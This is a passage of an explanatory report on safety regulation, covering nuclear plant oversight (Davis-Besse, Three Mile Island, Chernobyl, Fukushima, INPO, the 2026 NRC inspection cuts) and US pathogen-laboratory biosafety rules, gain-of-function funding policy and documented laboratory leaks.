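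Each sign had an innocent explanation or fell within a limit. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of untraced leakage, and the company later estimated that the leak that caused the hole was only 0.025 gallons a minute. Any leak through the vessel would have required a shutdown, but nobody had established that the water was coming from there. The inspectors did not know that boric acid and rust could be signs of a corroding lid, so they did not report them to specialists who might have recognised the problem. The regional manager who supervised the inspections did not know about the acid in the coolers.

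The industry and the NRC had also been too confident. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, they had considered this kind of damage in 1993 and agreed that someone would probably notice a leak before the lid corroded badly. France treated the same cracks as more serious and required frequent inspections, which led its operators to replace lids that showed signs of cracking.

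Davis-Besse's good record made matters worse, because the NRC regarded its owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and sent its spare inspectors to plants with known problems. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from the start of the colour system in 2000 until the hole was discovered.

### Why the plant kept running

Inspectors at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in similar tubes in early 2001. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor for refuelling anyway.

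In September, NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they used to judge the delay. They drafted a shutdown order, but the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to issue one, and it could not get that proof without shutting the plant down. It eventually accepted a compromise in which FirstEnergy would lower the reactor's temperature slightly, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary, and shut down by 16 February.

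The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that officials had "strong justification" for an earlier shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). The Inspector General also thought that the delay was largely due to the cost to FirstEnergy. The agency's commissioners unanimously rejected that charge, and the NRC (2003) called most of the Inspector General's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable, because the officials had not properly recorded their reasons. But it found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate was above the level of risk the agency normally accepts.

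The delay was probably less dangerous than the chance that workers would miss the hole altogether. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that they found it by chance while repairing a cracked tube. If they had missed it, the plant could have restarted and run until its next refuelling, about two years later. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted only another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown.

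FirstEnergy had better opportunities than the NRC to find the hole. Mainly because of the cost, it put off for more than a decade a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. In 2000 its schedule for restarting the plant left too little time to clean all the acid off the lid. The two-year shutdown that followed the discovery cost the company about $640 million.

### Three Mile Island and the memos that went nowhere

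Davis-Besse had another near miss before the 2002 discovery. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and took about twenty minutes to realise what was wrong. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did not damage the fuel.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both this reactor and the ones at Three Mile Island. Devanney describes in *A Little Background* how Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, suggested in November 1977 that it warn its customers. A colleague in the department responsible for training replied that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who led emergency cooling analysis, sent a much stronger memo, but the company still sent its customers no new instructions. It had also failed to tell them that relief valves had stuck open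 at its plants nine times.

Thirteen months after Dunn's memo, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, this time with the reactor near full power. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained that the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The commission criticised the operators' decisions but also found that their training had left them unprepared. Derivan is more sympathetic to the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, because he supervised the shift at Davis-Besse in 1977 and saw a trained crew make the same mistake.

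The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox knew enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. If the company had rewarded people for following up on a warning, or made one person responsible for doing so, the plant's operators would probably have known what to look for.

### Chernobyl and a new term

In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine switched off several protections to carry out a test, and the reactor exploded. The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. The term soon became popular, though it had no precise definition.

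INSAG's fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers managers and regulators as well as the people in the control room. INSAG also thought that following good procedures mechanically was not enough. At Davis-Besse, for example, cleaning the air coolers became routine, and workers could do it carefully without asking why the coolers kept needing it.

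INSAG's first account of Chernobyl relied on what Soviet officials had told the group, and it put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 INSAG revised that view and blamed a poor safety culture among the designers and regulators too. The reactor's control rods could briefly increase the power when they entered the core. The designers had known this since tests at another plant in 1983 but had not properly warned the operators. At Chernobyl, as at Three Mile Island, the people in the control room lacked information that others already had, so it would be misleading to use "safety culture" as a polite term for careless workers, as can easily happen.

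### Fukushima and regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about six metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but the company decided to study the question further before building any defences.

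An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima accident. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) quotes its conclusion that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It knew that the plant needed strengthening to meet new guidelines, but Scientific American quotes the inquiry as saying that the regulator left the company to act "autonomously".

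The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains everything, nobody has to take responsibility. The example of the Onagawa plant supports Curtis. It was closer to the earthquake and faced a similar wave, but its owner, another Japanese company, had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely.

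Regulators can also make the same mistakes as a company without being captured by it. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors mostly shared FirstEnergy's belief that the leaks were minor, and better training might have corrected that belief. Training would have helped much less at Fukushima, where the regulator already knew about the problem and did not insist on a fix. In 2012, Japan replaced that regulator with a new authority outside the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power.

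### Measuring a safety culture

NRC officials had not noticed how far FirstEnergy's safety culture had declined, because neither their inspections nor their indicators measured it directly. GAO wanted the agency to look for early signs of decline, but the NRC objected that this would mean interfering in how companies manage their plants. The agency changed its approach in 2006. An operator in the fourth column of the NRC's table must now normally have outsiders assess its safety culture.

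Assessing attitudes is difficult because nearly every company says it puts safety first. INSAG expected managers to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore advised assessors to look for visible evidence of people's attitudes.

Assessors usually begin with an anonymous survey that asks staff, for example, whether they would feel free to stop a job that seemed unsafe. A survey is cheap and reaches everyone, but employees may give the answers they think their managers want. Interviews are slower, but they let the assessor ask what happened the last time somebody stopped a job.

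The operator's corrective-action records are harder to fake. They list the faults staff have reported and what the company did about them. A recurring fault, or a repair that managers have postponed for years, suggests that the company puts production before safety. But a short list can mean either that the plant has few faults or that staff do not report them. At Davis-Besse, staff who reported a fault often had to fix it too, so some did not report what they found.

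Assessors also check whether staff can report concerns without being punished. American law prohibits nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns, and workers can go directly to the NRC, which tries to protect their identities. Several complaints from one plant may mean that its managers ignore bad news, but they may also mean that its workers trust the NRC.

The NRC's inspectors also record the likely cause of each finding. If at least 20 findings in a year involve human performance, or at least 12 involve the way the plant identifies and fixes problems, the NRC looks for a common weakness. A single finding in 18 months is enough if it suggests that workers are afraid to speak up.

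It is less clear whether good scores predict safe operation. In a 2014 paper, Stephanie Morrow of the NRC and two colleagues compared survey answers from about 2,900 employees at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' safety records. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several measures in the year of the survey, but the link with later performance was weaker. One reason may be that low scores are a result of trouble at a plant rather than a cause. In a 2010 review of research on many kinds of workplace, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's scores better than the scores predicted future injuries.

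Severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to test whether the scores predict them, so a good score should not reassure a regulator much. A bad score is still a good reason to investigate.

### Inspection by rivals

American power companies also inspect each other. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed that one company's accident could damage the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described the companies as "hostages of each other". The presidential commission that investigated the accident suggested INPO as a suitable body to evaluate plants independently.

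About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They compare it with the best plants in the industry, which is a higher standard than the NRC's rules, and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, so plant staff can speak more openly and the company has less reason to hide its faults.

The chief executives meet every year and learn how each other's plants have performed. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who understand the business and whose own companies would suffer from an accident there. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own together, adds financial pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and taking INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

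INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but this pressure had little effect until after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. In January 1988, when the closed plant was already losing money, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the owner that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The owner's top executives soon left.

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO began work. The average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to almost 90%. INPO's supporters credit it with much of this improvement.

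Other explanations for the improvements are that the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram also found that output rose by about 10% when states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few large companies bought many of the plants. Those changes came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s, but they could explain some of the later ones.

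INPO probably helped, since it gave executives a strong reason to fix faults that broke no rule, but nobody can say how much. Every American nuclear operator joined, so researchers have no comparable American plants outside it. The confidentiality that encourages frank discussion also stops outsiders from checking whether low ratings come before serious problems. INPO's regular evaluations did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

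### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC is now relying more on operators to find their own problems. In March 2026 it approved the largest changes to its inspection system since 2000. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), these and related changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The NRC argues that plants have become safer and that some inspections took many hours but found little.

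According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, NRC staff had proposed an annual engineering inspection that would take 175 hours instead of 280. The commissioners decided to hold it only every three years. If each inspection still takes 175 hours, that averages about 58 hours a year.

They also cut back the team inspection of how operators find and fix faults, even though this subject had produced more findings than any other. Teams will have two members instead of four and visit every three years instead of every two. This is harder to justify than cutting inspections that produce no findings, because FirstEnergy's system for fixing faults failed at Davis-Besse.

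White findings that operators identify themselves also no longer move a plant to a higher column, which gives operators a reason to look for faults and report them. Inspectors will record fewer findings of very low significance. This saves work, but the early signs at Davis-Besse also seemed minor to the people who saw them, and recording fewer findings makes a plant less likely to reach the thresholds of 20 and 12 that the NRC uses to detect a poor safety culture.

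The licensing proposal of September 2026 does not appear to change the inspection programme itself. Hale's list of the main changes does not mention the programme, but it does include less routine record-keeping by operators and new rules on reporting defects. Inspectors would therefore have fewer documents to review, as well as less time for reviewing them.

The NRC was already having trouble completing its inspections. In its review of 2025, it rated itself red on both completing its routine inspection programme and issuing inspection reports. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June. The commissioners also want regional inspectors to learn to help with licensing. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman whether the agency had properly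 considered the combined effect of all its reforms on safety.

The commissioners have ordered a review of the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin. If the NRC spreads the inspections evenly over three years, about a third of plants will not have had one by then. The review may also come too early to show whether inspectors are missing slow damage, since the corrosion at Davis-Besse continued for at least four years before anyone found it.

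## Containing pathogens in laboratories

Every American power reactor needs an NRC licence and has resident inspectors, but the United States has no general licence for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Most of these laboratories answer first to a committee at their own institution. The national rules they must follow depend on who pays for the work, which techniques they use and which pathogen they study.

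The broadest rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH first issued its guidelines in 1976, soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines cover research with this recombinant DNA and other artificial genetic material, and institutions must follow them to keep their NIH funding.

### From proposal to inspection

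Suppose a university scientist wants to test new drugs on tuberculosis bacteria, using a strain with an added gene that makes living bacteria glow. The NIH guidelines apply because of the added gene.

The scientist first assesses the organism. NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups, mainly by how ill they make a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Group 1 microbes do not normally make healthy adults ill. Group 4 microbes are often deadly, and there is usually no treatment. Tuberculosis bacteria are in group 3 because the disease can kill but drugs can usually cure it. The risk also depends on the procedure. Shaking a liquid can produce a fine mist that people breathe in, whereas dead bacteria cannot infect anyone.

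The scientist then proposes a biosafety level, one of four graded sets of practices, equipment and building features. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains draft new rules, explains that a risk group describes the microbe, while a biosafety level describes how to handle it. Work with a group 3 microbe often belongs at level 3, but the procedure can justify a higher or lower level.

The proposal next goes to the university's institutional biosafety committee, which has at least five members, two or more of them from outside the university. The committee assesses the risk itself, reviews the laboratory and the staff's training, and can require a higher containment level than the scientist proposed. Members cannot approve their own projects. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must publish the minutes of all committee meetings held since June 2025.

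The US government keeps a list of about 60 "select agents", pathogens and toxins that it considers severe threats to people, animals or crops. The list includes plague bacteria but not tuberculosis bacteria. To study plague, a university must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The FBI checks the background of everyone with access to the bacteria, and federal inspectors can visit without notice. Registration is the closest American equivalent of a reactor licence, and it applies to private companies as well as universities. In 2002, after someone had posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, Congress extended the programme to anyone who possesses a listed agent.

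Before work begins, the scientist must make sure everyone in the laboratory is suitably trained. The university's biosafety officer then checks that the laboratory follows the approved plan. At the University of Alabama, according to its *Project Registration* page, the officer inspects approved laboratories at random every year and investigates accidents and near misses. The committee receives the results, and the scientist must respond to any request for corrections. Unlike an NRC inspector, the officer works for the institution under inspection.

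The university must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. It must report some accidents immediately, including a clear exposure at biosafety level 2 and even a possible exposure at level 3 or 4.

### What each level adds

The CDC and NIH describe the four biosafety levels in a public manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level keeps the protections of the one below and adds more. Some AI developers have modelled their own safety levels on these biosafety levels.

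| Level | Example | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Washing hands, keeping food out, disinfecting benches | Coats, gloves and eye protection as needed | A door and a sink |
| 2 | Salmonella | Training on the particular pathogen, restricted entry, warning signs | A ventilated cabinet for work that may create a mist | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station, a way to sterilise waste |
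| 3 | Tuberculosis cultures | Stricter control of entry, medical monitoring of staff | A cabinet for all open work with the pathogen, and respirators where needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Changing clothes on the way in and showering on the way out | Sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone, filtered air, treatment of all liquid waste |

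Biosafety level 1 relies almost entirely on good habits. At level 2, a safety cabinet draws air away from the worker and filters it, which protects the worker from most of the mist. At level 3, the building is also a barrier, so a spill outside the cabinet should still not reach the corridor. At level 4, a suit or sealed cabinet separates workers from the pathogen completely.

This is defence in depth, but less of it is passive than in a reactor. Sealed walls need no power, but inward airflow depends on fans. Under the manual, designers of level 3 laboratories should therefore make sure that air does not start flowing outward if the fans fail. A needle that pierces a glove can also bypass several barriers at once, because the infected worker may leave the laboratory before anyone notices. To catch such accidents, the laboratory depends on staff to report them and on doctors to monitor the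 staff's health.

### Fixed levels or separate judgements

The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped using the four levels in the 2020 edition of its biosafety manual. Earlier editions had linked the levels to the four risk groups, and many people took this to mean that a group 3 microbe always needed a level 3 laboratory. The WHO now sets core requirements for every laboratory, such as training, good technique and safe waste disposal. Each laboratory then assesses the risk of each procedure and adds "heightened control measures" where needed. A third category, "maximum containment measures", is for the most dangerous work and roughly corresponds to level 4.

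Tuberculosis testing shows why the WHO's approach can be useful. Examining a patient's sputum under a microscope involves relatively few bacteria and creates little mist, while growing the bacteria involves handling far more of them. If both required a level 3 building, many poor countries could not afford to diagnose the disease. These buildings are also expensive to maintain, and one with broken fans may be less safe than a simple, well-ventilated room because its staff may still trust it. The WHO's approach lets a laboratory spend its money on training if human error is the main danger.

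Fixed levels are easier to check than risk assessments, because an inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of doors but needs much more expertise to tell whether an assessment was sound. Fixed levels also leave less room for wishful thinking, since an institution that assesses its own risks and cannot afford a cabinet has a reason to conclude that it doesn't need one. The same disagreement arises over prescriptive and goal-based rules for reactors.

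A risk assessment also needs data on past accidents, which are so scarce that a laboratory that rates an accident as "unlikely" is mostly guessing. *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity*, a paper by researchers from several countries and the WHO, argues for a risk-based approach and for systematic reporting of laboratory accidents.

In practice the two approaches overlap. American committees must also assess each experiment, and they can add protections to a level, such as respirators at level 2. NIH has asked the public whether risk groups are still a useful starting point. The WHO's method seems better for the many clinics that do routine tests, but fixed levels seem better for the few laboratories that work with pathogens capable of starting an epidemic, because one overconfident assessment there could harm people far outside the building.

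### Work that the rules miss

The NIH guidelines would not cover the tuberculosis experiment if the scientist used natural bacteria without the added gene, although the disease would be just as dangerous. Many universities review such work anyway, but NIH does not require it.

A company that receives no NIH money could also use the glowing strain without asking a committee. Ordinary workplace-safety law would still apply, and some cities have their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated recombinant DNA work since 1977, regardless of who funds it. Britain's national rules on dangerous pathogens and genetically modified microbes apply to both private and public laboratories.

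The select-agent programme covers private laboratories, but only if they have a listed agent. The list includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, but the related virus that causes covid-19 was not added during the pandemic. A 2024 policy on risky experiments also relied partly on a list. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, research fell into the policy's first category only if it combined a listed agent with a listed outcome. A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a newly discovered virus will not be on it.

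Even where the rules apply, the institution mostly reviews itself. Local reviewers know whether a laboratory's equipment works and whether its staff are careful, which a distant official may not. But the university wants the grant, and committee members may need their colleagues' goodwill when their own projects come up for review. The two outside members reduce this conflict of interest but can easily lose a vote. The NRC's resident inspectors combine local knowledge with independence from the operator, though giving every university biology department its own inspector would be expensive.

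### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its guidelines with a policy that would cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) as well as genetically modified organisms. A university would therefore have to review a tuberculosis experiment whether or not the bacteria had been given a gene that makes them glow. The policy would apply to all biomedical laboratory research with these hazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded from other sources. Companies that receive no NIH money would still not be covered.

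According to NIH's (2026) table comparing the draft with the current guidelines, an institution now registers its committee with NIH and updates the membership every year. Under the draft, it would instead have to promise in writing to follow the policy and describe how it will do so. It could not begin covered research until NIH approved this assurance. The assurance would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. It would work somewhat like a licence for the institution, although NIH would judge mainly paperwork.

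NIH would also have to approve research on newly discovered or artificial microbes that have no assigned risk group or recommended containment level. This addresses the weakness of relying on lists, because a microbe not yet listed would get more scrutiny instead of less.

Other changes would loosen the rules. A single committee member could approve some low-risk work, such as research on natural group 2 microbes. Committees could also allow a lower biosafety level for group 2 microbes, which now requires NIH's permission. Before the draft came out, microbiologists suggested giving local biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026). The draft would only partly do this, since NIH would still have to approve the first request to lower the level for work with a group 3 or 4 microbe.

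Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered, nor would plant diseases that cannot infect people. Microbiologists at the same meeting had disagreed about this, with some thinking plants were outside the committees' proper role and others fearing a gap in oversight of plant research that does not need a Department of Agriculture permit.

The draft's rules on accidents are probably its best feature. At levels 3 and 4, institutions would have to tell NIH about equipment failures that might have released a pathogen, even if a backup system worked. At Davis-Besse, similar warning signs did not reach the specialists who might have understood them. Institutions would also have to publish all their incident reports and could send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH could not use those confidential reports against them unless someone had caught an infection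 or a pathogen had escaped into the environment. This protection should encourage people to admit mistakes that did no harm.

The public comment period closed on 19 October. As of early December, NIH did not appear to have published a final version of the policy, which would take effect six months after publication. Until then, the current guidelines remain in force.

### The funding ban of July 2026

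Biosafety levels, committees and inspections make experiments safer while allowing them to go ahead. A ban removes the hazard by preventing the virus from being created. Ending the bomber flights in 1968 similarly prevented further crashes without making the bombs any safer.

The US government has banned federal funding for some research on pathogens. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new or stronger abilities. In June, NIH gave grant-holders 13 days to report projects that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. In July, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025).

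The permanent policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It replaces the 2024 policy but leaves the select-agent rules in force. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.
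- It could seriously harm society, for example through an uncontrolled outbreak or major damage to farming.

The definition covers any harmful biological agent, whether or not it is on a list. It also covers the creation of "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The policy generally still allows purely computational work, even when it is used to design a new organism. It separately bars federal funding for life-sciences research in countries the government considers a concern.

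Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their research meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, a panel of at least five people at the institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits. A new government board then reviews the proposal and normally has 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. The board must make sure the project will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and it cannot exempt research that already meets the definition.

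The board is an improvement on leaving the decision to the scientist's own institution. But the agencies that fund research will set it up, and it can only advise them. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency for such reviews. The scientist also still makes the first judgement. Funding agencies must check every scientist's statement, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those that report no concern. An experiment that the scientist and the agency both misjudge would therefore have at least a three in four chance of avoiding an audit that year.

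Implementation was incomplete in early December 2026. The board was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, but neither appears to have been announced. Elsewhere, the policy gives departments until 16 January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and institutions must have their review panels ready by the same date. Projects that NIH has already flagged remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

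### Arguments for and against the ban

The U.S. government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to do in any laboratory, however good. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the agency's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition on research that could "significantly endanger American lives". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, had called the 2025 order a "major step". The argument is strongest for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because even a very small chance of escape may be unacceptable when millions could die.

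The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* also quotes the society as saying that experiments raising safety concerns are "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function research. If so, a ban limited to those experiments would do little harm to science, and the dispute is largely about whether this ban is that narrow.

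The tuberculosis experiment shows how hard that is to judge. Bacteria exposed to a drug can become resistant to it, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. A reviewer would have to decide whether the risk of resistance was substantial and whether the result could seriously harm society. Under the policy, reviewers also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two careful committees could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

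Even some supporters of stricter rules worry about this. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said the ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Whatever the intention, a scientist who could lose federal funding for up to five years may avoid any project close to what the policy restricts.

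The ban also removes the hazard only where it applies. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Suppose ten federally funded laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an enhanced virus escape, a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the ban ends their work but one private laboratory with weaker containment takes it up, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape per year, the total risk is about the same as before.

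Some hazards exist whether or not anyone studies them. In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission. The ban prevents accidents that could happen while collecting and studying those viruses, but animals will still carry them and may infect people. The case for banning the creation of a new virus is stronger, because the hazard would not exist unless someone created the virus.

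## Documented laboratory leaks

Nobody knows how often pathogens escape from laboratories. Most countries do not require laboratories to report accidents, so researchers compile the record from medical journals, news stories and a few official databases. Their totals range from a few dozen events to almost 12,000 infections, depending on what they count.

### Counting infections

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on 94 reports found in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and three collections of accident and outbreak reports. The 94 reports described infections in 309 people, eight of whom died: three of meningococcal disease, two of plague, and one each of salmonella, Ebola and the human form of mad cow disease. The paper counts 16 pathogen escapes separately. In 12 of them, the pathogen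 got out of the building, sometimes in a parcel.

A later search by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), reported in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found more than twice as many infections. It counted 712 infected people in 250 reports for 2000 to 2024. The three extra years are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so it probably also found cases that the first search missed.

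Other totals are larger because they include different kinds of events. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reports about 11,900 infections since 1974, but 10,528 of them came from a single leak at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 incidents, including exposures that made nobody ill.

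Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, explain that the 309 recent infections are not comparable with the nearly 4,000 that researchers had recorded by 1976, because some of the earlier researchers asked laboratory staff directly about unpublished accidents. The lower figure therefore does not show that laboratories have become much safer, though they may have.

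Mishandling is probably the leading cause of laboratory infections, but nobody has measured its share well. Blacksell's team attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors, a category that runs from poor training to sniffing a dish of bacteria and includes suspected errors as well as proven ones. Half of the 309 people had the same kind of salmonella, most of them from one American outbreak among students and laboratory staff, and the team attributed nearly all of these cases to procedural errors. Without the salmonella cases, the share falls to about 41%. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* reports 338 infections from 2011 to 2020 and lists the incident that caused them as unknown in 84% of cases.

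### How much goes unreported

The clearest evidence of missing cases comes from surveys. A survey in Belgium found 94 laboratory-acquired infections between 2007 and 2012, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. Blacksell's team found only 28 in all of Europe over more than twenty years.

Canada shows the same gap. Since the end of 2015, its licensed laboratories have had to report every exposure to a pathogen that can cause disease in healthy adults. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 781 exposed people from 2016 to 2022, of whom 25 had confirmed or suspected infections. Blacksell's team found published reports of three Canadian infections in 21 years.

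Many workers don't report accidents even when they are supposed to. At a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals, workers told researchers about 29 accidents, of which they had officially reported only 16, according to *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*. Most of the 29 were scratches, bites and other minor injuries, so the share reported could be different for more dangerous accidents, such as a needlestick involving Ebola virus.

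Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, listed 71 accidents and deliberate releases, mostly involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or cause a pandemic. An earlier review of papers in PubMed found only three such reports. Manheim and Lewis point out that laboratories and governments, as well as workers, have reasons to keep quiet, since the laboratory may lose its funding and the government may be embarrassed.

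Some infections go unreported because nobody recognises them. A technician with a fever during a flu epidemic will probably assume they caught it outside the laboratory. Deaths are much harder to overlook, so the published record makes laboratory infections look deadlier than they are. Eight deaths among 309 infected people is a fatality rate of 2.6%, but if ten times as many people were infected and none of the others died, the true rate would be 0.26%.

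### A missing filter and a leaking drain

In early April 1979, workers at a Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The plant could run without the filter, so when production resumed, it blew anthrax spores over part of the city. At least 66 people died. The toll could have been much higher, but the wind was blowing away from the city centre, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch.

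Hospitals noticed the outbreak first, when patients arrived with an illness few doctors had seen. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They killed more than 100 stray dogs and other animals, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later worked out where the victims had been (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain.

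Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the accident in 1992. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance before the leak. Because the government had denied the accident for thirteen years, it could not openly share any lessons from it with other laboratories during that time.

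The leak at Pirbright, in southern England, came to light much faster. On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey. The disease rarely affects people but spreads very easily among farm animals, and Britain had been free of it for six years. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere in the world, but it was in use a few miles away at Pirbright, where a research institute shared a site with Merial, a vaccine company that grew the virus in batches of thousands of litres.

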